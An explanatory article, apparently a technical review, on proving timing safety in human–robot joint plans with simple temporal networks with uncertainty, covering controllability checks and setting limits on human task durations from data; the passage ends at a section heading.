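# Guaranteeing safety in human–robot joint plans when human timing is uncertain

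## What a timing guarantee promises

In a human–robot joint plan, a person and a robot each do part of a job, and some of the robot's actions have to come before or after the person's. Software can choose when the robot acts but not how long the person takes. A timing guarantee is a proof, completed before work starts, that the plan's timing rules will hold as long as the person's times stay within stated limits. The methods come from automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that works out which actions to take and when. Aerospace assembly is a typical setting. *Optimization of Temporal Dynamics for Adaptive Human-Robot Interaction in Assembly Manufacturing* (Wilcox, Nikolaidis and Shah, 2012) presents a scheduler for that industry, where it is hard to keep robots physically apart from people. The scheduler is meant to provide "strong guarantees for synchronization and timing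 of activities".

For example, a worker might need between 5 and 12 minutes to apply sealant to a frame. A robot must then bring a panel no earlier than the moment she finishes and no more than 3 minutes later. If the panel comes early, the robot is moving in the space where she is still working, and if it comes late, the sealant has begun to set. The robot can time its own arrival, but her finishing time isn't known until she finishes.

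### The plan as a graph

A *time point* is a moment in the plan, such as the start or end of an action. The sealant plan has three: S, when the worker starts; F, when she finishes; and P, when the panel arrives. A *requirement* is a limit the plan must meet on the time between two time points. Here P must come 0 to 3 minutes after F. A *contingent duration* is a length of time that an action takes, which the robot does not control and for which it knows only the minimum and maximum. Here the time from S to F is contingent and lies between 5 and 12 minutes.

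A *simple temporal network* contains only time points and requirements. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl defined it in *Temporal constraint networks* (1991). A network is *consistent* if at least one timetable satisfies all its requirements. The network is called "simple" because each requirement gives a single range. Their more general version also allowed alternatives, such as a commute of 30 to 40 minutes by car or at least 60 by bus, which make consistency much harder to check.

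To test for consistency, a planner redraws the network as a graph. Each time point becomes a node and each limit becomes an arrow. An arrow from X to Y marked w means that Y comes at most w minutes after X. The lower limit "F comes at least 5 minutes after S" is the same as "S comes at most −5 minutes after F", so it becomes an arrow from F to S marked −5. If we treat the worker's 5 to 12 minutes as an ordinary requirement for now, the sealant plan has four arrows.

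| Arrow | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S to F | 12 | She finishes at most 12 minutes after she starts |
| F to S | −5 | She finishes at least 5 minutes after she starts |
| F to P | 3 | The panel arrives at most 3 minutes after she finishes |
| P to F | 0 | The panel does not arrive before she finishes |

Adding the numbers along a route gives the upper limit it implies. The total from S to F to P is 15, so the panel arrives at most 15 minutes after she starts. A route that returns to its starting node is a cycle, and its total is an upper limit on the time between a moment and itself. That time is zero, so a negative total is a contradiction. In the sealant plan, the cycle from S to F and back totals 7 and the cycle from F to P and back totals 3, so neither is contradictory.

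Now suppose the robot is due at another station, so the panel must also arrive within 4 minutes of S. This adds an arrow from S to P labeled 4. The cycle from S to P to F and back to S then sums to 4 + 0 − 5 = −1, which would require the job to start at least a minute before it starts. The requirements conflict because the panel must arrive by minute 4 and she must finish by the time it arrives, but she cannot finish before minute 5.

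So a negative cycle rules out every timetable. Dechter and colleagues also prove the converse, that a valid timetable exists if no cycle is negative. Without a negative cycle, every time point has a shortest route from S, and the lengths of those routes are themselves a valid timetable. (With a negative cycle there is no shortest route, since another trip round always makes it shorter.) Let d(X) be the length of the shortest route to X, and suppose that an arrow marked w runs from X to Y. The shortest route to Y cannot be longer than d(X) + w, because one possible route goes through X. So d(Y) − d(X) ≤ w, which is the limit that the arrow represents. For the original sealant plan, these lengths give the latest possible times, F = 12 and P = 15. The lengths of the shortest routes back to S, with their signs reversed, give the earliest, F = 5 and P = 5. Dechter and colleagues credit the theorem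 to earlier work by Shostak, by Liao and Wong, and by Leiserson and Saxe. The theorem makes the test fast, because a standard shortest-path algorithm needs a number of steps that grows with the number of time points multiplied by the number of requirements.

### Why consistency is not enough

The original sealant plan passes this test, but passing doesn't guarantee that it is safe. The test establishes only that some combination of times works, and it treats the worker's finishing time as one the planner can choose. In one valid solution, she finishes at minute 8 and the panel arrives at minute 9. If she takes 12 minutes instead, the robot is in her workspace 3 minutes before she is done. If she takes 5, the panel arrives 4 minutes after she finishes, which is a minute too late.

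Fang, Wang and Williams (2022), in *Chance-constrained Static Schedules for Temporally Probabilistic Plans*, trace the fault to an implicit assumption that the planner controls the length of every action. In their example, an underwater vehicle needs at least 240 minutes to reach a site and at least 390 to collect samples there, and it must finish before a plume of hydrocarbons erupts, between 600 and 1,200 minutes into the day. As an ordinary network, the plan is consistent because 630 minutes of work fit before an eruption at minute 1,200. But this treats the eruption time as something the planner can choose. If the plume erupts at minute 600, the mission will be at least 30 minutes short.

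The remedy is to keep contingent durations separate from requirements, an idea Thierry Vidal developed with Malik Ghallab and with Hélène Fargier in the second half of the 1990s. In *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, Vidal and Fargier (1997) argued that where the outside world settles a duration, planners should check *controllability* instead of consistency. A plan is controllable if it can succeed in every situation that may arise. (A CSP is a constraint satisfaction problem, the wider family that includes these networks.) The result is the *simple temporal network with uncertainty*, or STNU, which is a plan written as time points, requirements and contingent durations. In the sealant plan, the planner sets S and P, and by the literature's convention "nature" sets F. Each choice nature can make turns the STNU into an ordinary network, such as one in which she takes exactly 8 minutes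 or one in which she takes exactly 11. All of these ordinary networks can therefore be consistent even though the robot cannot tell in time which one it is in.

Vidal and Fargier accordingly distinguished three levels of controllability, which differ in what the robot has to know:

- *Strong controllability* means that one timetable, fixed in advance, meets every requirement whatever the contingent durations turn out to be.
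- *Dynamic controllability* means that the robot can meet every requirement by reacting only to what it has already seen.
- *Weak controllability* means that a valid timetable exists for each set of durations, but the robot may need to know them in advance.

*Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* points out that a strongly controllable plan is also dynamically controllable, and a dynamically controllable plan is also weakly controllable. Weak controllability is usually not enough for work with people, because nobody can tell the robot in advance that the sealant will take 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Strongly controllable plans are the simplest to run, because the robot needs only a clock, but many sound plans are not strongly controllable.

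Hunsberger and Posenato (2025) say in *Recent algorithmic advances in simple temporal networks with uncertainty* that dynamic controllability is the property that matters most in many applications. Their running example shows the benefit of reacting to durations as they are observed. A technician drives to a client, which takes 20 to 40 minutes, and does a repair that takes 30 to 90 minutes. The repair must start within 10 minutes of arrival and no earlier than 10:00, and it must end by noon and within 135 minutes of the technician's departure. If the plan is treated as an ordinary network, one solution is to leave at 9:30, arrive and start at 10:00, and finish at 11:00. But this solution fixes the drive at 30 minutes and the repair at 60, and in heavy traffic the technician is still on the road at 10:00. In a strategy that works in every case, the technician also leaves at 9:30, but starts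 the repair 10 minutes after arriving if the drive takes less than 35 minutes, and 5 minutes after arriving otherwise. The repair then starts at most 45 minutes after departure, so even a 90-minute repair ends within the 135-minute limit.

### The form of the guarantee

A proof of strong or dynamic controllability shows that every requirement will hold if every human duration stays within its limits and the robot performs as modelled.

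*Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* assumes that contingent durations vary independently, so a plan must work for every combination of them, however unlikely. With ten human actions, there are 1,024 combinations of fastest and slowest times alone. A worker who is slow at one step because she is tired will probably be slow at the next, but the plan must still work if she is slowest at one and fastest at the other. It can therefore fail the test because of a combination that would hardly ever occur. Fang and colleagues relax this requirement by replacing the limits on durations with probability distributions. The guarantee then weakens to a cap on the chance of failure, which was 5% in their underwater mission.

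The guarantee depends mainly on the condition that human durations stay within set limits. In the mathematics, this is true by definition. Bhargava and Williams (2019), in *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks*, describe the contingent limits as something nature is guaranteed to respect. On a factory floor, a worker may not stay within them. If she takes 13 minutes, outside those limits, the proof no longer applies, but the plan can still succeed. A robot that waits for her to finish will still arrive on time, whereas one that follows a fixed timetable may not.

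"Performs as modelled" also includes unstated assumptions. The panel must arrive on schedule, and if the robot's own travel time varies in ways it cannot correct, that time must be modelled as a contingent duration. The robot must also find out what the worker has done. Hunsberger and Posenato assume, as most of the literature does, that it can react the instant she finishes. *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* is slightly stricter and lets a decision depend only on past events. The difference hardly matters when the robot has 3 minutes to spare. A sensor that reports her finish a minute late matters more, because it leaves the robot only 2.

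### Protecting people and protecting the schedule

The sealant requirement's lower limit, 0, keeps the robot out of the worker's space, and its upper limit, 3, keeps the sealant usable. Both are just numbers on arrows in the graph, and tests of consistency and controllability don't distinguish between them, so the designer has to, especially when a plan fails. Hunsberger and Posenato note that once designers have found the offending cycle, they can repair a failed network by weakening a requirement or narrowing an uncertain duration. In the version with the 4-minute deadline, the offending cycle has the numbers 4, 0 and −5, and adding 1 to any of them restores consistency. Raising the 4 to 5 delays the other station by a minute. Raising the 0 to 1 lets the robot in a minute before the worker finishes. Changing the −5 to −4 means asserting that she can do the job in 4 minutes, which needs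 evidence.

The distinction also affects what happens when a job overruns, because waiting can preserve the order of events but cannot extend a deadline. Huang, Skoury and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, scheduled two robots, with no people present, to glue and screw together a timber slab measuring 2.4 by 6 metres. The adhesive imposed a deadline much like the sealant's, about 15 minutes at 20°C for one stage of the work. To prevent collisions, they put tasks that would need the same space into different groups, and neither robot could begin the next group until both had finished the current one. If one robot ran late, the other waited, so they stayed apart however long the delay. Waiting could not keep the adhesive from setting, so the schedule used a shorter time limit than the adhesive's actual one, as a buffer. The worker would face the same problem if her sealant began to set when she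 started and needed its panel within 15 minutes. If she took 16, a robot that waited for her would keep her safe, but the panel would be too late for the sealant.

Rules about order can therefore help keep people safe. In *CoBOS* (2024), a scheduler for a person and a robot who place parts in a shared assembly area, either can pick up a part and then wait outside while the area is occupied. *CoBOS* rightly lists collision avoidance as a further requirement, because a timing guarantee covers when actions happen, not where the person and robot are. Gombolay, Wilcox and Shah (2018), in *Fast Scheduling of Robot Teams Performing Tasks with Temporospatial Constraints*, give examples of both kinds of limit: the team must complete its work within one shift, and robots must stay at least 4 metres from other agents. A simple temporal network can express the shift limit, which is between two time points,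 but not the 4-metre limit, which is a distance.

Protection against contact comes from the robot cell and its safety equipment. The international standard for such cells, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has separate clauses on minimum distances, on monitoring the robot's speed and on the protective stop, an automatic halt when a person comes too close. These measures have to work whether or not the plan is on time. The worker may finish, let the robot approach, and then lean back in to smooth a bead of sealant. A proof that the panel arrives after F does not protect her at that moment. She needs the protective stop, which may delay the panel enough to break the 3-minute requirement that the proof had covered.

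## Describing the plan and setting limits on human times

A timing guarantee covers only the plan as written, so an error in the description carries over into the proof. Writing the plan as an STNU takes four steps.

1. List the time points. Each should be a moment that a sensor or a person can report, because the robot cannot react to an event it never learns of.
2. Mark whether the planner or nature controls each time point. The planner controls S only if the worker begins when told.
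3. Write the requirements, and note whether each limit protects a person or the schedule.
4. Attach a minimum and a maximum to every action whose length the robot does not control, and record where the two numbers came from.

Designers need to choose carefully how finely to divide the work. In *Assessment of Scheduling and Plan Execution of Apollo 14 Lunar Surface Operations*, Marquez set out to compare the planned and actual timelines of the mission's two moonwalks. The plan for the second put large parts of the work under a single task, "geological traverse", and so had too little detail to compare with what the astronauts did. Marquez analysed the first moonwalk because its plan listed steps that showed when each task began. In the sealant plan, a designer could add a time point for when the frame's first side is finished, if a sensor can detect this. The robot would then detect partway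 through whether the worker is running slow.

The robot's task times need the same scrutiny, because a robot may have to slow down or stop when a person is nearby. Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat human task times as random but robot task times as fixed by the robot's chosen path. Sandrini, Faroni and Pedrocchi (2025), in *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts*, express the effect of a nearby person as a ratio: the robot's time for a task while the person does a particular job, divided by its time when working alone. They estimate the ratio from past runs. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, installed a robot in an electric-motor factory. The robot slows to 70% of its normal speed when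 someone enters an outer zone and stops if they come closer.

Suppose the panel's journey takes 2 minutes at full speed and almost 2.9 minutes at 70% speed. The sealant plan then needs a fourth time point, R, for when the robot sets off. The robot controls R, and the journey from R to P becomes a contingent duration of 2 to 2.9 minutes. If the robot leaves the moment the worker finishes, the panel still arrives within the 3 minutes, but a 10-second protective stop on a slow journey would make it late.

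### Common errors

Even in an STNU, a designer can mistakenly treat a human action as controllable. Suppose a supervisor wants the sealant applied within 12 minutes because another crew needs the station. That deadline is a requirement, and the check should establish whether the plan can meet it. If the designer enters 12 minutes as the upper bound of the contingent range, the proof will rest on the assumption that the worker always meets the deadline.

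A factory's standard times can mislead in a similar way. In a time study, an observer times the work and then, to get a fair norm, adjusts the result for how briskly the person seemed to be working. Competent people will sometimes take longer than this norm, so it is not a maximum.

Designers also leave out time that belongs to no particular task. Kim and colleagues timed three experienced workers soldering motor cables and found a mean of 141 seconds over 37 measurements. When they included walking and switching between tasks, the step took 162.8 seconds, about 15% longer. Their full-shift projections also include a 10-minute break after every 50 minutes of work, in line with Korean labour rules. With these breaks, a 12-minute job started 45 minutes into a cycle takes 22 minutes to finish.

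Waiting for a colleague is harder to foresee. On Apollo 14's first moonwalk, the commander was photographing experiments while the other astronaut operated a "thumper" for a seismic test. Both had to keep still each time it went off. The plan had scheduled the two tasks at different times, but they overlapped, and the photography took two and a half times longer as a result, according to Marquez. Timing the photography on its own would not have revealed this delay. If the designer knows what causes a wait, the plan should include that wait separately. Cuellar and colleagues do this with explicit "wait" tasks, which hold one team member back until a named task is finished. In an STNU, the same rule is a requirement between two time points. The limits on the human action itself have to allow for waits and interruptions that nobody can predict.

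### How far people depart from planned times

NASA planned the Apollo moonwalks to the minute. Apollo 14's first moonwalk was supposed to last about 4 hours and 15 minutes, but it overran by about 30 minutes, or 13%. The astronauts kept to schedule for the first 50 minutes and then fell steadily behind. At one point the commander was 25% over his planned time. Marquez compared planned and actual durations for 49 tasks, counting each astronaut's tasks separately.

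| Type of task | Number | Mean overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing equipment | 12 | 44.5% | 49.3% |
| Main work, operations | 9 | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| Main work, science | 14 | 26.4% | 82.3% |
| Logistics | 10 | −3.7% | 55.6% |
| Moving across the surface | 4 | −24.4% | 41.1% |
| All tasks | 49 | 23.3% | 62.4% |

The spread matters more than the averages for setting limits. The standard deviation was 62%, so a plan that allowed every task an extra 23% would still have had many overruns. The figure for moving across the surface is negative because the astronauts skipped some of these trips to make up time, and a skipped task enters the average as a very short one. Anyone who takes limits from such records has to remove skipped tasks first, or the minimum will be far too low.

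*Operational Assessment of Apollo Lunar Surface Extravehicular Activity* (Miller, Claybrook and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to all 11 moonwalks of Apollo 14 to 17. Only one finished ahead of schedule, according to Maderer (2018), who wrote about the study for the researchers' university. Crews were at times an hour behind, and they lost most of that time walking or driving across the surface. Cameron Pittman, a software engineer who built a timeline tool for such missions, reports in Hurtling through Space's *Marvin* (2018) that after roughly the first hour, 79% of the points on the recorded timelines were behind schedule. In the few exceptions, the crew had almost always saved time by cutting earlier tasks.

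These later figures measure "time behind", which is a task's actual start minus its planned start. Delays accumulate in this measure, so a task can begin 30 minutes late and still take as long as planned. An STNU requires the length of each task, so the designer needs both its start and end times.

Moonwalk times were hard to predict because hardly anyone had done the work before. Experienced people doing a repetitive job are more predictable, but they are still occasionally slow. In the motor factory, some cycles took more than 3 minutes, over a quarter longer than the mean, when workers were tired or had to correct a mistake.

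### Choosing the limits

The quickest way to set limits is to ask someone who knows the job, but their estimates can be badly wrong. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Spine Surgery Duration*, studied 3,376 operations at a South Korean hospital. The surgeons' estimates were on average 44.6 minutes too short, and the typical error in either direction was 59.8 minutes. A statistical model cut that error by about 20 minutes. *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* covers 55,495 operations of many kinds at another hospital. Estimates from the hospital's record system were off by 51.8 minutes on average, and those from a learned model by 39.6. Better prediction reduces these errors, but much of the variation remains, and even a good prediction of the usual time does not provide an upper limit.

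Planners often deal with this by adding a fixed percentage to the estimated time. Marquez lists recommendations for spacewalks and moonwalks: 20% for the Space Shuttle, 25 to 30% from the Apollo 14 crew, and 50% both for the International Space Station and in a later review of Apollo. None of these margins would have covered the overrun in the commander's photography.

If the actual job has been timed before, the simplest upper limit is the longest time observed. Suppose the worker has applied the sealant 19 times under similar conditions and the longest took 12 minutes. If these timings and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have come is equally likely, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the longest. The next job therefore has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of taking more than 12 minutes. After n observations the chance is 1 in n + 1, or slightly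 less if ties are possible. This holds for any distribution, which is useful because human times have long tails.

By the same argument, there is another 5% chance that the next job will be shorter than all 19. This matters because a plan based on her taking at least 5 minutes may bring the panel too late if she takes 4. With the shortest and longest of 19 timings as limits, there is about a 10% chance that the next will fall outside them. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 39 timings.

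The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 timings she might have produced, and some sets contain no slow job. If the jobs are independent, the probability that all 19 fall among her fastest 90% is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%. In that case, she will exceed the limit more than 10% of the time. A designer who wants to be 95% confident that the upper limit covers at least 95% of jobs needs 59 timings, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05. Even a true 5% may be too high for frequent work, since a worker who seals 40 frames a week would overrun about twice a week.

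With more data, the designer can base the limit on a quantile (a value that a chosen share of the timings do not exceed) instead of the slowest job, which may have included a dropped tool or a fire drill. The chance that the next job exceeds the k-th longest of n is about k in n + 1, so the fifth longest of 99 also leaves 5%. But reducing the chance to 0.1% requires 999 comparable timings, and few factories have published anything on this scale. *Dataset of workers operation durations in assembly tasks*, which describes the lack of public data as a major bottleneck, has a little over 180 records for each of four workers. Even if all of one worker's records were for the same task, the next job would still have a chance of about 0.5% of exceeding the longest. Designers can also use the whole distribution instead of two limits, but the guarantee is then probabilistic.

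### When past times are a poor guide

The rule fails if the order of the timings carries information, most clearly when people are still learning the task. In *Coordinating Human-Robot Teams with Dynamic and Stochastic Task Proficiencies*, Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay (2020) asked 18 people to assemble six LEGO kits five times each. They modelled the average time on attempt i as c + k·e^(−βi), where c is the time people eventually settle at, k sets how much extra time they need at first, and β is how fast that extra time shrinks with practice. For one kit, the fitted time roughly halves between the first attempt and the fifth. The lower limit is therefore the one that fails, because a learner may beat her previous fastest time on almost every attempt but seldom exceeds her slowest.

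Fatigue has the opposite effect, so late in a shift the chance that the next job will be the slowest so far is higher than 1 in n + 1. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0 (2026)*, a survey of research on factory work, cites Thürer and colleagues' finding that performance drops sharply after a spell of accelerated work. Timings taken in the first hour, or during a rush, may therefore underestimate how long jobs take during the rest of the day.

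A change of worker can matter more than either. In Ko and colleagues' models, the surgeon's identity was the strongest predictor of how long an operation took, ahead of the type of procedure. Under the rule, the 37 motor-factory timings seem to leave a chance of about 1 in 38 that the next will be longer than all of them, but they come from only three people. For a newcomer, the relevant sample is those three workers. If all four are exchangeable, the newcomer has a 1 in 4 chance of being the slowest on average.

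It helps to keep separate records for each worker and each part of the shift, and to leave out the first few attempts. Limits also need testing on jobs done after the designer set them. The study of 55,495 operations tested its predictions this way, using 46,767 cases to build the model and the latest 8,728 to test it. About 22% of its operations had no historical average. For work like that, the range should be wide until timings accumulate.

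### Narrow and wide limits

Setting wide limits can make a workable plan fail the check. Suppose the frame must leave the station within 18 minutes of S, and the robot needs 4 minutes to fasten the panel once it arrives. The worker must then finish by minute 14. With an upper limit of 12, the plan passes with 2 minutes to spare. If one job then takes 15 minutes and the designer raises the limit to match, the plan fails the check, because no strategy can fit 4 minutes of fastening between minute 15 and minute 18. The plan would still work whenever the worker finished within 14 minutes.

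Changing the plan is better than putting the limit back to 12, which would restore the proof but still let a 15-minute job miss the deadline. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories (2025)* describes a job-shop scheduler that gives every task a minimum and a maximum duration. If the plan then fails the check for dynamic controllability, the scheduler either changes the weight it gives to its soft deadlines or enlarges a time buffer. Similarly, the sealant plan could let the frame leave a minute later or have the panel fastened faster. If neither is possible, the designer can set the limit at 14, state how often the worker is likely to exceed it, and arrange a safe response for when she does. In each case, the designer sets the limit from the timings before running the check and does not change it because of the result.

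### How the robot changes the worker's timing

A worker's time depends partly on what the robot does, but fixed limits assume it does not. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Castro, Roberts and colleagues, 2017), 32 people stacked blocks and sorted shapes with a robot arm. Half of them pressed a button when they were ready for the robot's next move. The other half worked to a pace set by the robot, which allowed them the median time that the first group took in its successful runs. If people worked at the same speed either way, about half of the robot-paced runs should have failed, but 85.4% succeeded. Limits based on the button-pressing group would therefore have been wrong for the other group. The failures also matter, because a person who fell behind in the stacking task could be in the assembly area at the same time as the robot.

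People may also settle into a rhythm with the robot. Partners who repeat a task together often fall into a shared pattern of movement and timing, which Cuellar and colleagues describe as *entrainment*, and studies have found the effect with robots too. The timings used to set the limits should therefore be measured while people work with the robot moving as it will in production, and measured again if its speed or path changes.

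One objection, on the worker's behalf, is that a limit that began as a description of how long she takes can become a quota, especially if supervisors see every overrun. She may then hurry, or skip a final check of the bead of sealant. Her recorded times get shorter, the designer tightens the limit to match, and the timings alone don't show that the quality of the work has fallen.

Evidence on how much pressure robot pacing creates is limited. Castro and colleagues found little difference in reported job strain between their two groups, although people who followed the robot felt less free to decide how to work (3.16 against 3.64 on a five-point scale). But their participants were mainly students who did each task only three times, so the study provides little evidence about a full shift. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* cites a warning from Grosse and colleagues that errors and absenteeism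 caused by strain can quickly erase the savings that efficiency models predict. Strain also threatens the guarantee, because tired workers are more likely to exceed time limits based on how fast they worked when fresh.

The objection is strongest where the person has to keep up with the robot. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives (2025)* instead describes a robot feeding an assembly line that changes its speed to suit each worker, partly to keep them from feeling overloaded. In the sealant plan, the robot can wait for the worker to finish, so she doesn't have to keep to a 12-minute limit. Managers can also keep the timings out of performance reviews and let her run over without penalty. Some durations can be negotiated, as when a therapist agrees to shorten a session, but the person doing the work has to agree before the designer enters the shorter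 time.

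## Checking whether one fixed timetable is enough

Once the human times have limits, the designer can first check whether the plan is strongly controllable, meaning that the robot can follow a timetable fixed in advance. Fang and colleagues define this property using *outcomes*. An outcome gives every contingent duration an exact length within its limits. An STNU is strongly controllable if one set of times for the planner's own time points satisfies every requirement in every outcome.

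### Replacing each requirement by its worst case

The standard test, from Vidal and Fargier's *Handling contingency in temporal constraint networks* (1999), removes every time point that the planner doesn't control and leaves an ordinary network of the rest. In the sealant plan, the test removes F and keeps S and P.

Suppose the worker starts at S and takes d minutes, where d is between 5 and 12. The panel's arrival time, P, must not be earlier than her finish at S + d, so P − S must be at least d. A fixed arrival time has to satisfy this for every d, including d = 12, so P − S must be at least 12. The panel must also arrive no more than 3 minutes after she finishes, so P − S can be at most d + 3. This limit is tightest when d = 5, which makes it 8 minutes. No fixed arrival time satisfies both limits. In the graph, the arrow from S to P has the number 8 and the arrow back has −12, so the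 cycle totals −4 and the plan fails.

If the panel may arrive up to w minutes after she finishes, the upper limit becomes 5 + w. This must be at least 12, so the narrowest window that works is 7 minutes, and the panel must then arrive at exactly minute 12. The window must be at least as wide as the gap between her fastest and slowest times. The length of the job itself doesn't matter, so a job that takes 57 to 60 minutes would pass with the original 3-minute window.

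Any requirement that involves a contingent time point fits one of three patterns. In the table, l and u are the shortest and longest times for an action, and C is a time point that the planner controls.

| Requirement | Replacement | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The action ends at least a minutes after C | It starts at least a − l minutes after C | The action is fast |
| C comes at least a minutes after the action ends | C comes at least a + u minutes after it starts | The action is slow |
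| Action 2 ends at least a minutes after action 1 ends | Action 2 starts at least a − l₂ + u₁ minutes after action 1 starts | Action 1 is slow and action 2 is fast |

An upper limit fits the same patterns once the designer rewrites it as a lower limit with the two events swapped. The sealant's limit, "P comes at most 3 minutes after F", becomes "F comes at least −3 minutes after P".

The third pattern applies if the robot's journey also varies. If the journey takes 2 to 2.9 minutes, the planner controls only the departure, R. To avoid arriving early, the robot must leave at least 0 − 2 + 12 = 10 minutes after S. To avoid arriving late, it must leave at most 5 + 3 − 2.9 = 5.1 minutes after S. The earliest allowed departure is now 4.9 minutes after the latest. The narrowest workable window grows from 7 minutes to 7.9 because, on a fixed timetable, the robot's 0.9 minutes of variation adds to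 the worker's 7.

A fixed timetable works in every outcome exactly when each requirement, taken alone, holds in every outcome, so the planner can check each requirement against its own worst case. The test is therefore not too strict, even though it may assume that the person is slow on a job for one requirement and fast on the same job for another, which cannot both happen.

*Uncertainty in Soft Temporal Constraint Problems* (Rossi, Venable and Yorke-Smith, 2011) explains that any timetable that satisfies the reduced network is also valid for the real plan. A successful check therefore also produces the schedule. If the check fails, the negative cycle gives the size of the shortfall. The −4 in the sealant plan means the window must grow by 4 minutes, the range of her times must shrink by 4 minutes, or the two changes together must total 4 minutes. A slower-setting sealant would provide the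 extra time without letting the robot in early.

The test is fast because it replaces each requirement once, without listing the outcomes, and then runs the ordinary consistency test on a network no larger than the original. The total number of steps is therefore *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the plan's size. For 100 time points and 300 requirements, the number of steps in the consistency test scales with their product, 30,000. If 30 of those time points were contingent, trying every combination of fastest and slowest times would take more than a billion consistency tests. Bhargava and Williams show that strong controllability also becomes much harder to check when a requirement contains alternatives.

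### When a fixed timetable is worth its cost

A fixed timetable is the natural choice when the robot cannot tell what the person is doing. According to Rossi and colleagues, Vidal and Fargier had this case in mind, and also work such as production planning, where other activities depend on knowing the full sequence beforehand. Poor communication has a similar effect. In *Solving Dynamic Controllability Problem of Multi-Agent Plans with Uncertainty*, Casanova, Pralet and colleagues point out that when contact is intermittent, each team member has to act without news of events that only the others can see.

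People may also need to know the robot's times. Fang and colleagues note that oceanographic missions often have a timetable for each day as a common reference for a large crew. In a factory, if the panel always moves at minute 12, someone at the next station can stay clear then. A fixed time is also easier to audit. With a 7-minute window, the auditor only has to compare minute 12 with the worker's earliest and latest finishes. If the robot's times depended on the worker's times, the auditor would have to check the rule that produces them.

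The main drawback of a fixed timetable is waiting. If the worker averages 8 minutes and the panel always comes at minute 12, the sealed frame sits idle for an average of 4 minutes, a third of the time from start to arrival. A fixed timetable also rules out plans that would work well with a sensor, such as the original sealant plan.

*Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (van den Houten, Planken and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed schedules with an STNU method that chose start times as activities finished. The simulated projects had 10 to 100 activities, which shared limited resources and varied randomly in duration. On one set of 50-activity projects with modest variation, the fixed schedules took about 3% longer, counting only the cases that both methods solved. With twice the variation, the fixed schedules held in about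 41% of cases on that set, compared with 67% for the STNU method.

With modest variation, the fixed schedules succeeded in 86% of cases and the STNU method in 77%, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers built the fixed schedules from sample durations, or from durations long enough for about nine in ten activities, and counted a success whenever a schedule held in a simulated run. The STNU method succeeded only if the plan first passed a check covering every duration within the limits. The fixed schedules did not have to pass a test of strong controllability.

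The 3% may also be too low for plans like the sealant one. In these projects, every minimum and maximum delay ran from the start of one activity to the start of another, so an activity that finished early could never break a fixed schedule. But in the sealant plan, if the worker finishes early, a panel on a fixed timetable may arrive after the sealant has begun to set.

Fixed timetables also leave little room for error in the limits. If the 12-minute limit comes from 19 past timings, a robot that always arrives at minute 12 will reach the workspace while she is still there in about one job in 20, and she will then depend on the protective stop. Raising the limit to 15 minutes makes this rarer, but the window must then be at least 10 minutes wide. The designer may have chosen a fixed timetable because there is no sensor, but without one the upper limit also needs more margin. Fang and colleagues'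 fixed schedules with a risk limit make this trade-off explicit.

### Weak controllability

Weak controllability reverses the order of events, so the planner learns every duration before choosing a timetable to suit them. Sumic and Vidal (2024), in *A more efficient and informed algorithm to check Weak Controllability*, describe the condition as relying on an "oracle" that supplies the durations just before the work begins.

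The sealant plan passes, because if the robot is told in advance that the worker will take 8 minutes, it can bring the panel at minute 8. But a plan can pass and still be impossible to carry out safely. Suppose the panel's journey takes exactly 4 minutes and the robot cannot pause on the way. To arrive no more than 3 minutes after she finishes, it must leave at least a minute before she finishes. It must therefore leave by minute 4 if she will take 5 minutes, but no earlier than minute 8 if she will take 12. Each duration has a valid departure time, but at minute 4 nobody can tell the robot how long she will take. A proof of weak controllability therefore supports a safety claim only if the robot will know the durations before work starts.

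Weak controllability is the easiest of the three kinds for a plan to satisfy, but the hardest to test. An ordinary consistency test can determine whether a workable schedule exists for any one outcome, and Vidal and Fargier showed that only combinations of the shortest and longest values of each contingent duration need testing. The number of these combinations still doubles with each contingent duration.

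The shortcut for strong controllability does not help, because the timetable may now change with the durations and only combinations of durations that can occur on the same job matter. Suppose a planner gives each sealing arrow its worst case, 5 from S to F and −12 from F back to S. The cycle totals −7, but this is a false alarm, because it assumes the worker is both fast and slow on the same job. To avoid this, a search must track which value of each duration each route has used. It can no longer keep only the shortest route to each time point, because a longer route that used different durations may be part of a genuine negative cycle.

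Testing weak controllability is *co-NP-complete*. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Here the proof is a single combination of durations that fails a consistency test. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in co-NP. Vidal and Fargier suspected that the problem was this hard, and Morris and Muscettola proved it in 1999. No polynomial-time test can exist unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Whether P equals NP is still unknown.

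Many real plans are still sparse enough to check. Sumic and Vidal's algorithm looks for pairs of routes that split at one time point and rejoin at another, and compares their worst cases. In one example, two actions start together, the first taking 10 to 15 minutes and the second 20 to 30. The second must end 10 to 20 minutes after the first ends. If the first takes 15 minutes and the second 20, the gap is only 5 minutes, so the plan is not weakly controllable. Sumic and Vidal tested the algorithm on random sparse networks of 20 to 1,000 time points. When contingent durations made up 20% of the links, it was far faster than trying every combination and only slightly slower than a standard shortest-path calculation. At 30%, its performance began to deteriorate. Its running time is still exponential in the worst case.

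### Durations agreed before work starts

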